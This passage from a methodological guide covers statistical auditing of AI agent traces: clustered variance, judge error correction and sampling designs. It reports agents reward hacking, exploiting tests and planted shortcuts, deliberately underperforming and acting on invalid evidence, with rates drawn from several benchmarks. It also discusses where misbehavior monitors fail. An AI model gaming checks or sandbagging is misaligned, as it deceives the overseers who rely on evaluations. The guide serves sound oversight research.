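The coding runs in the example archive have a ρ of only about 0.03, even though the rate on busy tasks (8%) is almost seven times the rate on quiet ones (1.2%), because both rates are close to zero on a scale that runs to 100%. An agent that misbehaves in 84% of runs on one task in twenty, and never on the others, has an overall rate of 4.2% and a ρ of about 0.83. Loopholes can produce that pattern. For example, METR found that o3 hacked one RE-Bench task in every run.

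The effect of similarity among runs of the same task on the variance depends on how the auditor draws the runs. If the auditor draws 400 runs at random from the whole archive, the simple formula is correct for the archive, however unevenly misbehavior is spread across tasks. If the auditor draws runs from every task, the tasks are strata, and similarity within them reduces the variance. If the auditor reads runs from only some tasks, or generalizes to tasks outside the archive, the tasks are clusters, and similarity within them increases the variance.

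### Linearization and the bootstrap

Real samples have unequal weights and different numbers of runs per task, so auditors need a more flexible method than 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Linearization is the standard one. The Hájek rate is a ratio, and its error is close to a sum of one score per trace:

score = w × (y − estimated rate) / Σw

The auditor adds up the scores within each task to get a task total, u, and then calculates the variance from the totals:

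variance = Σ T/(T − 1) × Σ (u − average u)²

The inner sum is over the T sampled tasks in a stratum, and the outer sum is over the strata. The formula holds however similar the runs of one task are, because it uses only the differences between task totals.

Suppose an auditor reads five runs of each of 60 tasks, with equal weights, and finds 12 misbehaving runs among the 300, or 4%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.13 points however those 12 runs are spread across tasks. Linearization gives 1.04 points if they come from 12 different tasks, and 2.41 points if they come from three tasks with five, five and two misbehaving runs. The second linearization estimate depends on only three tasks with any misbehavior.

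The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling:

1. Within each stratum, draw as many tasks as the sample has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the sampled traces of each drawn task, with their weights, and calculate the weighted rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates as the interval.

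Resampling must draw whole tasks. Resampling individual traces would treat five runs of one task as five independent observations, which the method is meant to avoid. Under an outcome quota, one task can have traces in both the successful and the failed stratum. The auditor should then draw the task as a unit, with all its traces, and recalculate the weights so that each outcome keeps its true share.

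Both methods give poor intervals when few tasks contain misbehavior. In the sample with cases in three tasks, the normal interval runs from below zero to almost 9%. The bootstrap interval runs from 0% to about 9%, with a lower limit of 0% because almost 5% of the resamples leave out all three tasks. The true rate can't be zero, because the sample contains 12 misbehaving traces. The logit interval, 1.2% to 12.5%, is more believable, and its width shows how uncertain the estimate is.

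Other problems appear when the sample has few tasks of any kind:

- The bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (T − 1)/T on average. That is a 20% shortfall with five tasks in a stratum and a 50% shortfall with two.
- A stratum with one sampled task adds nothing to the estimated variance, however uncertain its rate is. Auditors can merge it with a similar stratum.
- The multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The usual replacement comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of tasks minus the number of strata. With one stratum, it is 2.20 for 12 tasks and 3.18 for four.

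No correction makes four tasks informative about tasks in general. Reading more runs of them doesn't help much either.

### When an audit finds nothing

If no trace in the sample shows misbehavior, the estimated variance is zero and every bootstrap resample gives a rate of zero, so neither method produces a useful interval. The auditor can still calculate an upper bound. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of finding no misbehavior in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

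If n traces contain no cases of misbehavior, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 traces with no cases. The 36.9% quoted earlier for zero cases in eight runs is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at that end instead of 5%. The same two-sided method gives an upper limit of 1.2% for zero cases in 300 traces.

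Suppose the 300 runs are five runs of each of 60 tasks, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, the effective sample size is 100, and the upper bound is about 3%. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 60 and the bound would be 4.9%. With one run of each of 300 tasks, the bound would be 1% for any ρ.

The 3% bound is approximate, because ρ alone doesn't determine how likely a task is to show no misbehavior in its runs. Suppose some tasks have a loophole that the agent takes half the time, and the rest have none. This also gives a ρ of about 0.5, but on a task with a loophole, the agent will nearly always take it at least once in five runs, and the bound is about 2.5%.

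The auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample that contains no misbehavior, and has to estimate it from a similar behavior or from another agent on the same tasks. If neither is available, counting each task once gives a safe bound.

Unequal weights also raise the bound. Suppose an auditor reads 200 successes and 200 failures from the example archive and finds no misbehavior. Successes make up 76% of the archive's runs but only half the sample, and all the undetected misbehavior could be among them. Finding none in 200 successes is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5% among successes, so the bound for the archive is 0.76 × 1.5%, or about 1.1%, rather than the roughly 0.75% that 3/400 would give.

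### SWE-Marathon

The 1,300 runs of *SWE-Marathon* come from 13 combinations of agent software and model, each making five attempts at each of 20 tasks. In 13.8% of them, agents had tried to exploit the environment or the checks. The standard error of that figure depends on the claim it is meant to support:

| Claim about | Standard error if ρ = 0.1 | Standard error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,300 runs | 0 | 0 |
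| New attempts by the same agents at the same tasks | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Attempts by these agents at other tasks of the same kind | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |

The values of ρ are assumptions, but anyone can calculate the real value from the project's released traces. With 65 runs per task, even a modest ρ of 0.3 gives a design effect of 20.2, which makes the 1,300 runs equivalent to about 64 independent ones. A 95% interval for other tasks would then be about 5% to 23%, using the t multiplier for 20 tasks.

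Even that interval treats the 20 tasks as a random sample of long programming tasks, but the developers chose them for difficulty, realism and resistance to shortcuts. Before accepting a task, they had an adversarial agent look for ways to cheat, and they revised tasks with confirmed exploits. Agents may well try to cheat more often on tasks without this screening. The runs are also clustered by model, since four of the nine models each appear in two of the 13 combinations.

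*SWE-Marathon*'s error bars for success rates show one binomial standard error, with the number of attempts as n. For an agent that passes 25 of its 100 attempts, this standard error is 4.3 percentage points. If attempts at the same task had a correlation ρ of 0.5, the standard error for generalizing the rate to other tasks would be 7.5 points.

Comparisons between agents can be more precise than the separate rates suggest, because every agent attempted the same tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 tasks five times. Agent A cheats in every run of five tasks, agent B cheats in every run of four of those five, and neither cheats in any other run. Their rates are 25% and 20%. Treating the rates as coming from independent samples of 20 tasks gives the difference a standard error of about 13.5 points. Calculating the difference task by task reduces the standard error to 5 points, because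 the agents behave identically on 19 tasks. The difference is still too small to establish that A cheats more often than B.

### DMAIC-Bench

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when their own results show that the next analysis would be invalid. The agents carried out statistical studies of industrial quality problems. At some points the data showed that a prerequisite had failed, for example because a measuring gauge was unreliable. The paper calls these points NO-GO decisions. The benchmark has 97 tasks drawn from only 15 industrial cases.

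At matched points in the workflow, 13 models chose correctly in 92% of the decisions where continuing was right and in 19% of the NO-GO decisions. Each model faced 52 NO-GO decisions, 676 in total. If these were independent, the standard error of the 19% would be 1.5 points. With 15 cases and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between decisions in the same case, it would be about 4.7 points, and the 95% interval would be roughly 9% to 29%. Even this wider interval is far below 92%, so clustering hardly affects the main finding.

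Sampling error matters a great deal to the ranking of the models. Eleven of the 13 models got between 17% and 25% of NO-GO decisions right, a difference of four decisions out of 52. A single model's rate has a standard error of about 5.5 points before any allowance for clustering. Peng and colleagues calculate confidence intervals clustered by case for these rates, which are more suitable for comparing models.

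The automated score counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent disregards the result in its final report. Experts in industrial quality control therefore also reviewed the claims in 11 agents' reports, at 60 checkpoints from 12 cases. They estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports in 47% of the NO-GO decisions that they reached, with an interval from 31% to 61%.

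Sixty independent checkpoints would give a slightly narrower interval, 34% to 60%. Resampling checkpoints individually would give about the same interval, because it treats two checkpoints from one factory problem as unrelated. Resampling whole cases allows for the possibility that one case misleads every agent. With five checkpoints per case and a ρ of 0.1, the standard error rises from 6.4 to 7.6 points. With the t multiplier for 12 cases, the interval becomes about 30% to 64%. A higher ρ would widen it further, and 12 cases are too few to estimate ρ well.

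The review supports the claim that this failure is common, probably occurring in between a third and three fifths of such decisions. It can't show whether the rate is above or below one half.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest score is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

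Each score is the average of a model's cheating rates in 25 scenarios. Faisal describes the scores as percentages of scenarios, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would then be a fifth of one scenario. Its 25 rates must add up to 20 percentage points, so it could have cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or in a smaller share of its runs in several scenarios.

Calculating a binomial interval requires the number of runs, which the tracker's overview does not give. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant for each of the 25 scenarios, there would be 125 runs per model, but 62.8% of 125 is 78.5, which is not a whole number of runs. If every scenario had the same number of variants and no runs were lost, the published scores would require at least eight variants per scenario, or 1,000 runs per model. The true total could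 be smaller or larger because scenarios may have different numbers of variants.

Claude Opus 5.5's published rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of that width. If Gray Swan made 1,000 runs, a binomial interval would be 2.9% to 5.3%, so the published interval would reflect a design effect of about 7. That would be unsurprising, since agents may cheat often in some scenarios and never in others.

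A rough worst-case interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, the highest, doesn't require the number of runs. A scenario's rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the rates vary most if the model always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others. The 25 scenarios then count as 25 observations, and the interval is about 42% to 83%. If the model also behaved identically in all scenarios from the same environment, there would be 11 observations, and the interval would be roughly 29% to 97%. Either way, the model cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra in scenarios like these.

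The order of the best models is much less certain. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, 0.3 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. If all of Astra's cheating was in one scenario, 36% of bootstrap resamples would omit that scenario and give Astra a score of zero. A change of 7.5 percentage points in one scenario's rate would close the gap between the two models. Since every model faced the same scenarios, the right comparison is scenario by scenario, as with *SWE-Marathon*'s tasks.

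## Errors of the judge and of the sample used to check it

The corrections described so far assume that the judge labels traces correctly. If it doesn't, even a well-weighted sample only estimates how often the judge flags traces, which may be far from how often agents misbehave. Auditors can correct for the judge's errors after measuring them on traces that people have labeled. Those traces are also a sample, and choosing them badly can make the correction wrong.

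### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A judge's sensitivity is the share of misbehaving traces that it flags. Its specificity is the share of clean traces that it does not flag. Its precision is the share of flagged traces that contain misbehavior.

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reads all 10,000 runs in the example archive:

| | Misbehaving runs | Clean runs | All runs |
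|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 378 | 287 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 42 | 9,293 | 9,335 |
| All | 420 | 9,580 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.7% of the runs, although only 4.2% misbehave. It wrongly flags 3% of clean runs and misses 10% of misbehaving ones, but because clean runs outnumber misbehaving ones by 23 to 1, it produces 287 false alarms and only 42 misses. Of the 665 runs it flags, 378 misbehave, a precision of 57%.

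Now suppose the auditor tests the same judge on a validation set of 100 misbehaving and 100 clean traces. The judge flags 90 of the misbehaving traces and 3 of the clean ones, so its precision is 97%. This is higher than its precision in the archive because misbehavior is twelve times as common in the validation set. Readers who see only the 97% will think that nearly every flag in the archive is right, when 43% of them are wrong.

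Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. This judge labels 96.7% of the archive correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label 95.8% correctly.

False alarms and misses can also cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true rate at which they cancel, which is 23% for this judge. The judge overstates true rates below 23% and understates those above it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, but its estimated rate was off by only four percentage points. A judge like that can be good enough for estimating a rate but unreliable about any single trace.

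### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If θ is the true misbehavior rate, the judge flags a share of the misbehaving runs and a smaller share of the clean ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which takes its name from the authors of a 1978 paper:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

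For the example judge, this is (0.0665 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0365/0.87, which is the true 4.2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language-model judges and notes that it fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1. Such a judge flags clean and misbehaving traces at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J and equals 0 for such a judge and 1 for a perfect one.

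When misbehavior is rare, an error in the judge's assumed specificity changes the corrected rate much more than an error in its assumed sensitivity. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 98% when it is actually 97%, the corrected rate rises from 4.2% to 5.3%. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% when it is actually 90% raises the corrected rate only to 4.7%.

### Impossible values and wide intervals

The corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags fewer traces than expected from its false alarms alone. If the example judge flagged 2% of another agent's runs, the formula would give −1.1%. The formula can also give a rate above 100% if the share of traces flagged is higher than the judge's sensitivity.

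Corrected rates are more likely to be negative when the specificity is estimated from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one movie catalog from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalog fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative estimates with zero. This makes a single result presentable, but it makes an average of many results too high, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged. The judge in that study cleared 91 of 94 negative examples. With so few examples, its true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

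When a judge misses most misbehavior, the true rate can be hard or impossible to calculate from what it flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of the defects. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no formula can recover the true rate there. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the paper calculates a true rate between 29% and 56%. It treats this range as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity by type of defect but the flagged rate by conversational turn.

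Even a good judge can leave a wide interval, because the validation set adds its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues use this variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among the n traces that the judge read, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and misbehaving traces in the validation set.

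With all 10,000 runs judged and a validation set of 100 clean and 100 misbehaving traces, the estimated misbehavior rate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 7.9%. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so judging more runs would hardly help. If people read 200 randomly drawn traces and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

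Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the numbers of clean and misbehaving validation traces to shorten the interval. In the example archive, their rule would use about 177 clean traces and 23 misbehaving ones, which would lower the standard error to 1.5 points, still no better than ignoring the judge. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, and found that human labels alone would have given a lower variance than any of the corrected judges. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge beat human labels alone. A specificity of 99% would make the judge worthwhile in the example archive, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

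The variance formula assumes that traces are independent. An audit with several runs per task can instead use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks, and can also redraw the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each resample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this method with 82 scientific papers as the clusters instead of tasks.

### Judges that err differently on successful and failed runs

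A judge may find misbehavior harder to spot in a run that ends in success, and may mistake an honest agent's confused attempts in a failed run for cheating. The next table uses invented error rates for such a judge, applied to the example archive:

| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 70% | 99% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Failed | 95% | 92% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
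| All, weighted | | | 6.1% | 4.2% |

The corrected rates in the first two rows match the true ones, and weighting them by 76% and 24% gives the true 4.2%.

An auditor who instead pooled 200 successful and 200 failed runs to measure the judge's errors would find an average sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 96%. Correcting the weighted 6.1% with those figures gives 2.0%, less than half the true rate. The false alarm rate is too high because half of the validation runs failed, compared with 24% of the archive. Weighting the validation labels to match the archive would fix only the overall rate. Correcting within each stratum also gives the right rates for successful and failed runs separately, which the auditor can combine for any other mix of outcomes.

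Correcting the judge's errors separately in each stratum requires enough validation labels in every one. The variances of the corrected rates then add across strata as in any stratified sample, but each also includes error from that stratum's validation traces.

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of judge error rates to correct the results of two models creates a bias proportional to 1/J, and that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J². One judge of biology answers had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. In one of the paper's two case studies, correcting with shared error rates ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J between the models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

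A judge's errors can also differ between benchmarks. Mohl and colleagues used a language model to look for leaked answers and found that, in simulated customer service conversations, GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a leak when the customer mentioned an order number, although customers are supposed to supply such details. Measuring the false alarm rate on coding tasks would not have revealed this problem.

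### Two-phase sampling

In two-phase sampling, a judge labels many traces, and people then check separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged traces. The auditor estimates the misbehavior rate from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to divide the traces into strata.

Suppose people check 100 of the 665 flagged runs in the example archive and 100 of the 9,335 unflagged ones:

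| Judge's verdict | Runs | Runs checked | Misbehaving | Weight | Runs represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 100 | 57 | 6.65 | 379 |
| Not flagged | 9,335 | 100 | 1 | 93.35 | 93 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 58 | | 472 |

The estimate is 4.7%. Estimates from many such samples would average 4.2%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. This standard error is half that from 200 traces drawn at random, and just over a third of the 1.9 points from the Rogan–Gladen correction with 100 clean and 100 misbehaving traces.

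About 64% of these samples of unflagged runs would contain no missed case, and the misbehavior rates estimated from them would center on 3.8%. If a check of 100 unflagged runs finds no misbehavior, up to about 3% of all unflagged runs could still contain it, which would be 280 missed runs in the archive.

The judge can read just a sample of the archive. If it reads a random 2,000 of the 7,600 successful runs, each of those runs has a weight of 3.8. If people then check one in 20 of the runs it did not flag, each checked run has a weight of 3.8 × 20, or 76.

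The same 200 human labels can measure the judge's errors, but only if each label is weighted by the number of runs it represents. Without weights, the judge flagged 57 of 58 misbehaving runs and cleared 99 of 142 clean ones, which suggests 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Putting those figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a misbehavior rate of −35%. With weights, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 97%. The sensitivity is still very uncertain because the single missed case represents 93 runs.

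One of the language-model scanners used by Mohl and colleagues looked for tasks with unclear answer formats. It flagged 14 of the 20 cases that people confirmed, or 70%. After they weighted the cases to account for how the traces were sampled, its estimated sensitivity was 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%. The estimate was lower because the cases the scanner missed came from much larger groups of unchecked traces, so each counted for more.

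Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, used two-phase sampling to study search relevance on the social network Threads. Users could ask for "more NBA news", for example, and a language model judged whether a post matched the request. The researchers checked 300 pairs of requests and posts, drawn by verdict:

| Judge's verdict | Pairs in the frame | Pairs checked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
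| Irrelevant | 2,212 | 90 | 24.6 |
| Partial | 14,138 | 120 | 117.8 |
| Relevant | 32,526 | 90 | 361.4 |

The judge's precision for relevant posts was 94.4%, with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%. This calculation needs no weights, because all the pairs it uses come from the "relevant" stratum and have the same weight. The judge's sensitivity, however, must be weighted. If people had rated 85 of the 90 "relevant" pairs and 30 of the 120 "partial" pairs as relevant, the raw sensitivity would be 85/115, or 74%, but the weighted sensitivity would be 90%.

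Human labels also contain errors. In the Threads study, three people rated each of the 300 pairs, and all three agreed on only 118. A seventh rater settled most of the other cases, and the researchers excluded four pairs for lack of evidence. None of these raters saw the judge's verdict, but the labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the scanners' output for the test set. Seeing a verdict can influence people to agree with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

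### Enriched validation sets

An enriched validation set contains a larger share of misbehavior than the population does. Auditors build such sets because misbehavior is rare. A random sample from the example archive would need about 2,400 traces to include 100 that contain misbehavior.

MALT, a collection of agent traces from METR, is enriched for misbehavior. Of its 2,690 manually reviewed runs, 1,676 (62%) show a behavior that threatens an evaluation, such as reward hacking or deliberate underperformance. METR found many of these by searching for suspicious runs and produced most of the others by instructing models to misbehave. It warns that the frequency of these behaviors in MALT is not a meaningful base rate. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while flagging 5% of the benign ones. A judge that caught 85% of bad runs at that false alarm rate would have a precision of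 97% on the reviewed runs but only 43% in the example archive.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works on an enriched set, provided that the judge treats misbehaving and clean traces the same way in both places. Other common corrections fail. With the example judge and a validation set that is half misbehaving, these are the results for the archive:

| Method | Estimated rate |
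|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.2% |
| Add the average error in the validation set to the flagged rate | 10.2% |
| Apply the validation set's misbehavior rates among flagged and unflagged traces | 15.2% |

The last two methods assume that misbehavior is as common in the validation set as in the archive. They work with a random validation sample, or with one whose labels the auditor has weighted to match the archive.

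The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the archive as on the sample used to check it, and this can be false. METR notes that MALT's prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may misbehave more subtly elsewhere. If so, a judge would catch a smaller share of the misbehavior in the archive than on MALT, and the corrected rate would be too low.

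### BAITBENCH

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but did not help on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labeled 1,258 runs and on average classified 57.1% as reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of runs.

Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels, deliberately focusing on difficult cases, especially those where the judges disagreed. After they removed unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of the remaining 25 (76%). They state that this was not a random validation sample and do not treat 76% as an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The judges are probably more accurate than that on easy runs, but this sample can't be used to estimate by how much.

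Agreement between the judges doesn't show that their verdicts are correct either. They gave the same verdict in 23 of the 25 cases, but the human disagreed with both in five. The judges may share blind spots that a third model would also have.

A random check stratified by the two judges' verdicts would have been more informative. Both judges flagged 681 runs, neither flagged another 496, and they disagreed on 81. People could have read 50 random runs from each group and weighted each run by 13.6, 9.9 or 1.6, respectively, to reflect the size of its group. The sample would then have included 50 of the disputed runs and still given an estimate for all 1,258.

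The study also has a good reason to correct its rates separately for each type of task, because its two judges agreed much less on one type than on the others. On tasks whose data contained no real pattern to learn, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Their agreement on these tasks, adjusted for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 on the other two types.

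### BenchShield

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) built a reward-hacking detector that uses records from the evaluation software as well as the agent's trace. They selected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs, and human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%). That figure is the rate among the selected trajectories, not among all of the more than 31,000 runs.

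The main test of the detector was also a constructed sample. It used tasks where examining the files alone could not show whether an agent had cheated, and it had 144 cases:

| Type of case | Cases | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, no cheating | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, shortcut available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

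The detector's reported accuracy of 96% (121 correct verdicts out of 126) excludes the 18 cases where it reached no verdict. If its abstentions on exploits count as misses, its sensitivity is 83%, not 96%.

Exploits made up 42% of the test cases. Among cases with a verdict, the detector attributed 53 to the agent, and 50 of those were exploits, a precision of 94%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be 51% in an archive where 4.2% of runs contain misbehavior. It would be 36% if every clean run there resembled those of honest agents with a shortcut available, since the detector wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 such runs on which it gave a verdict.

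Zheng and colleagues also tested a language model that saw the task, the trace and the score but not the evaluation software's records. It missed 65% of the hacking runs and falsely flagged 62.5% of the others, so it flagged clean runs at almost twice the rate of hacking runs (its sensitivity and specificity add up to 0.725). The Rogan–Gladen formula can in principle correct the rate reported by such a judge if its error rates are exactly known and stable, but the judge should be replaced rather than corrected this way.

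### How many traces to read

The planning figure of about 200 traces from Mohl and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is a rounded one. For a true rate of 10% and a margin of five percentage points, the exact number depends on the grader's sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 177 |
| 0.50 | 292 |

All three figures follow from one formula, where θ is the true rate and h is the margin of error:

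n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ × sensitivity) / (sensitivity × h²)

The formula assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, that people check every flag so that no false alarms remain, and that the auditor knows the sensitivity exactly. It also assumes that the traces are independent rather than clustered.

Each assumption can raise the number of traces needed. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and an unchecked false alarm rate of 3%, the number rises from 177 to about 248. With five runs from each sampled task and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, it rises from 177 to about 319. Mohl and colleagues expect the effect of correlation to be modest and suggest that it might make their intervals too wide, but that is likely only for an audit that covers every task.

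Their assumed range of sensitivities was also too high for some scanners. They measured a sensitivity of 25% for one scanner, and at that level the formula requires about 600 traces.

A margin of five points is too wide for rare misbehavior. In the example archive, it would exceed the 4.2% rate itself. At a sensitivity of 0.80, estimating that rate to within one point would take about 1,950 traces, even if all the other assumptions held.

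Ruling out a high rate takes fewer traces. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80, finding no violations in about 75 traces shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The same result takes about 120 traces at a sensitivity of 0.50, and about 300 for a judge like the one in *Catching One in Five*, with a sensitivity of 0.20.

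## How an audit study should report its sample and its rates

Readers can check or reuse an audit's rates only if they know how the auditors chose and labeled the traces. Most of this information fits in a paragraph and a small table. Public opinion researchers already have rules for disclosing it, and recent papers on agent logs add more.

### Total survey error

Total survey error is a framework that lists the ways a survey estimate can differ from the truth. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, adapt it to records of online behavior. They separate errors of measurement, which affect the value recorded for each unit, from errors of representation, which affect how well the sample stands for the population. Both have close equivalents in an audit:

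| Kind | Error | In a survey | In an audit of agent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Validity | The questions don't capture the concept | The rubric misses some misbehavior or counts harmless conduct |
| Measurement | Response | People misremember or hide the truth | The trace omits some of what the agent did |
| Measurement | Processing | Coders misclassify answers | The judge mislabels traces |
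| Representation | Coverage | The list of households is incomplete | The archive has lost some traces |
| Representation | Sampling | The people drawn differ from the rest of the list | The traces drawn differ from the rest of the archive |
| Representation | Nonresponse | Some people refuse to answer | The judge reaches no verdict on some traces |
| Representation | Adjustment | The weights are wrong | The weights are wrong |

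According to *Total survey error*, a review of the framework, most surveys don't estimate all these errors because doing so would place heavy demands on their design. The review argues that the framework's lasting value is in planning, when researchers have to balance costs against several kinds of error.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same idea to language-model judges. Three judges rated 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. An auditor in that position would gain more from adding a judge than from reading more traces. In this study and another of political content, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for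 such differences. Averaging over several judges can't correct a mistake they all make, so auditors still need human labels.

### Disclosure rules for public opinion research

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is a professional body that sets disclosure rules for its field. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) covers analyses of news articles and social media posts as well as interviews, which makes it a useful model for audits of traces, although it doesn't bind agent auditors. Researchers who publish results must disclose:

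- the population, the unit of analysis and the dates of the material
- the sampling frame, any part of the population it leaves out, and the rules for excluding content
- whether they drew a probability sample, analyzed everything or chose units some other way, and any quotas they used
- how they calculated the weights, or a statement that they used none
- the sampling error, and whether it allows for weighting and clustering
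- the number of human coders, and any estimates of how well the coders agreed
- what they used AI for, and how people checked its output

On request, researchers must also give the unweighted number of cases behind each subgroup estimate within 30 days.

Some of these rules are new. The 2021 version, reproduced in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, didn't require researchers to say when they had used no weights, and it had no section on AI.

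The code does not require weighting. An auditor could comply with its disclosure rules by reporting the raw 6.75% from the example archive, disclosing the quota, and stating that the figure is unweighted. But another part of the code bars researchers from applying a result to a wider population than their sampling methods justify, so the auditor would have to present 6.75% as the rate in the 400 traces, not as the rate in the agents' runs.

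### Guidance on agent logs

Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for analyzing agent logs. Evaluators should decide what kind of claim the analysis will support, check that the logs contain everything the judge needs, and compare the judge's labels with human ones, if possible on traces that weren't used to write the rubric. They should also calculate the behavior's rate separately for successes and failures before studying its effects. A report that follows this last principle gives readers the two rates they need to correct for an outcome quota.

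Kirgis and colleagues' own case study shows why a report should state its exclusions. They examined 50 airline tasks from the customer service benchmark tau-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25. The average chance that an agent would succeed in all five attempts was 20.8% with all 50 tasks and 40.0% without the flawed ones. They published both figures, so readers can see that excluding the flawed tasks nearly doubled the result.

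Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a judge on a stratified sample that includes traces it did not flag, with human raters who can't see its verdicts. But neither their seven steps nor the four principles of Kirgis and colleagues include weighting by selection probability. An auditor could follow both guides, oversample failures as Dubois and colleagues suggest, and still publish a raw percentage that is far from the true rate.

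Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on where labels come from in *CatchBench*, which tests methods for catching agent failures before, during and after a run. One part tests whether a method can identify capabilities that an agent was given but did not need for its task. It contains 1,187 agent configurations, each listing the capabilities an agent was given. The labels come from four processes, including agreement between two language models and the deliberate addition of unneeded capabilities. Every record has a tag that identifies its process.

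The tags exposed a flaw in one source of 340 configurations, where the needed capability always came first in the list. A rule that kept the first capability and flagged the rest got a perfect score on that source without reading any names. Combining all the sources into one score would have hidden this flaw. Zhao and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a benchmark number until the benchmark's makers publish how they produced the labels and test those labels for such shortcuts.

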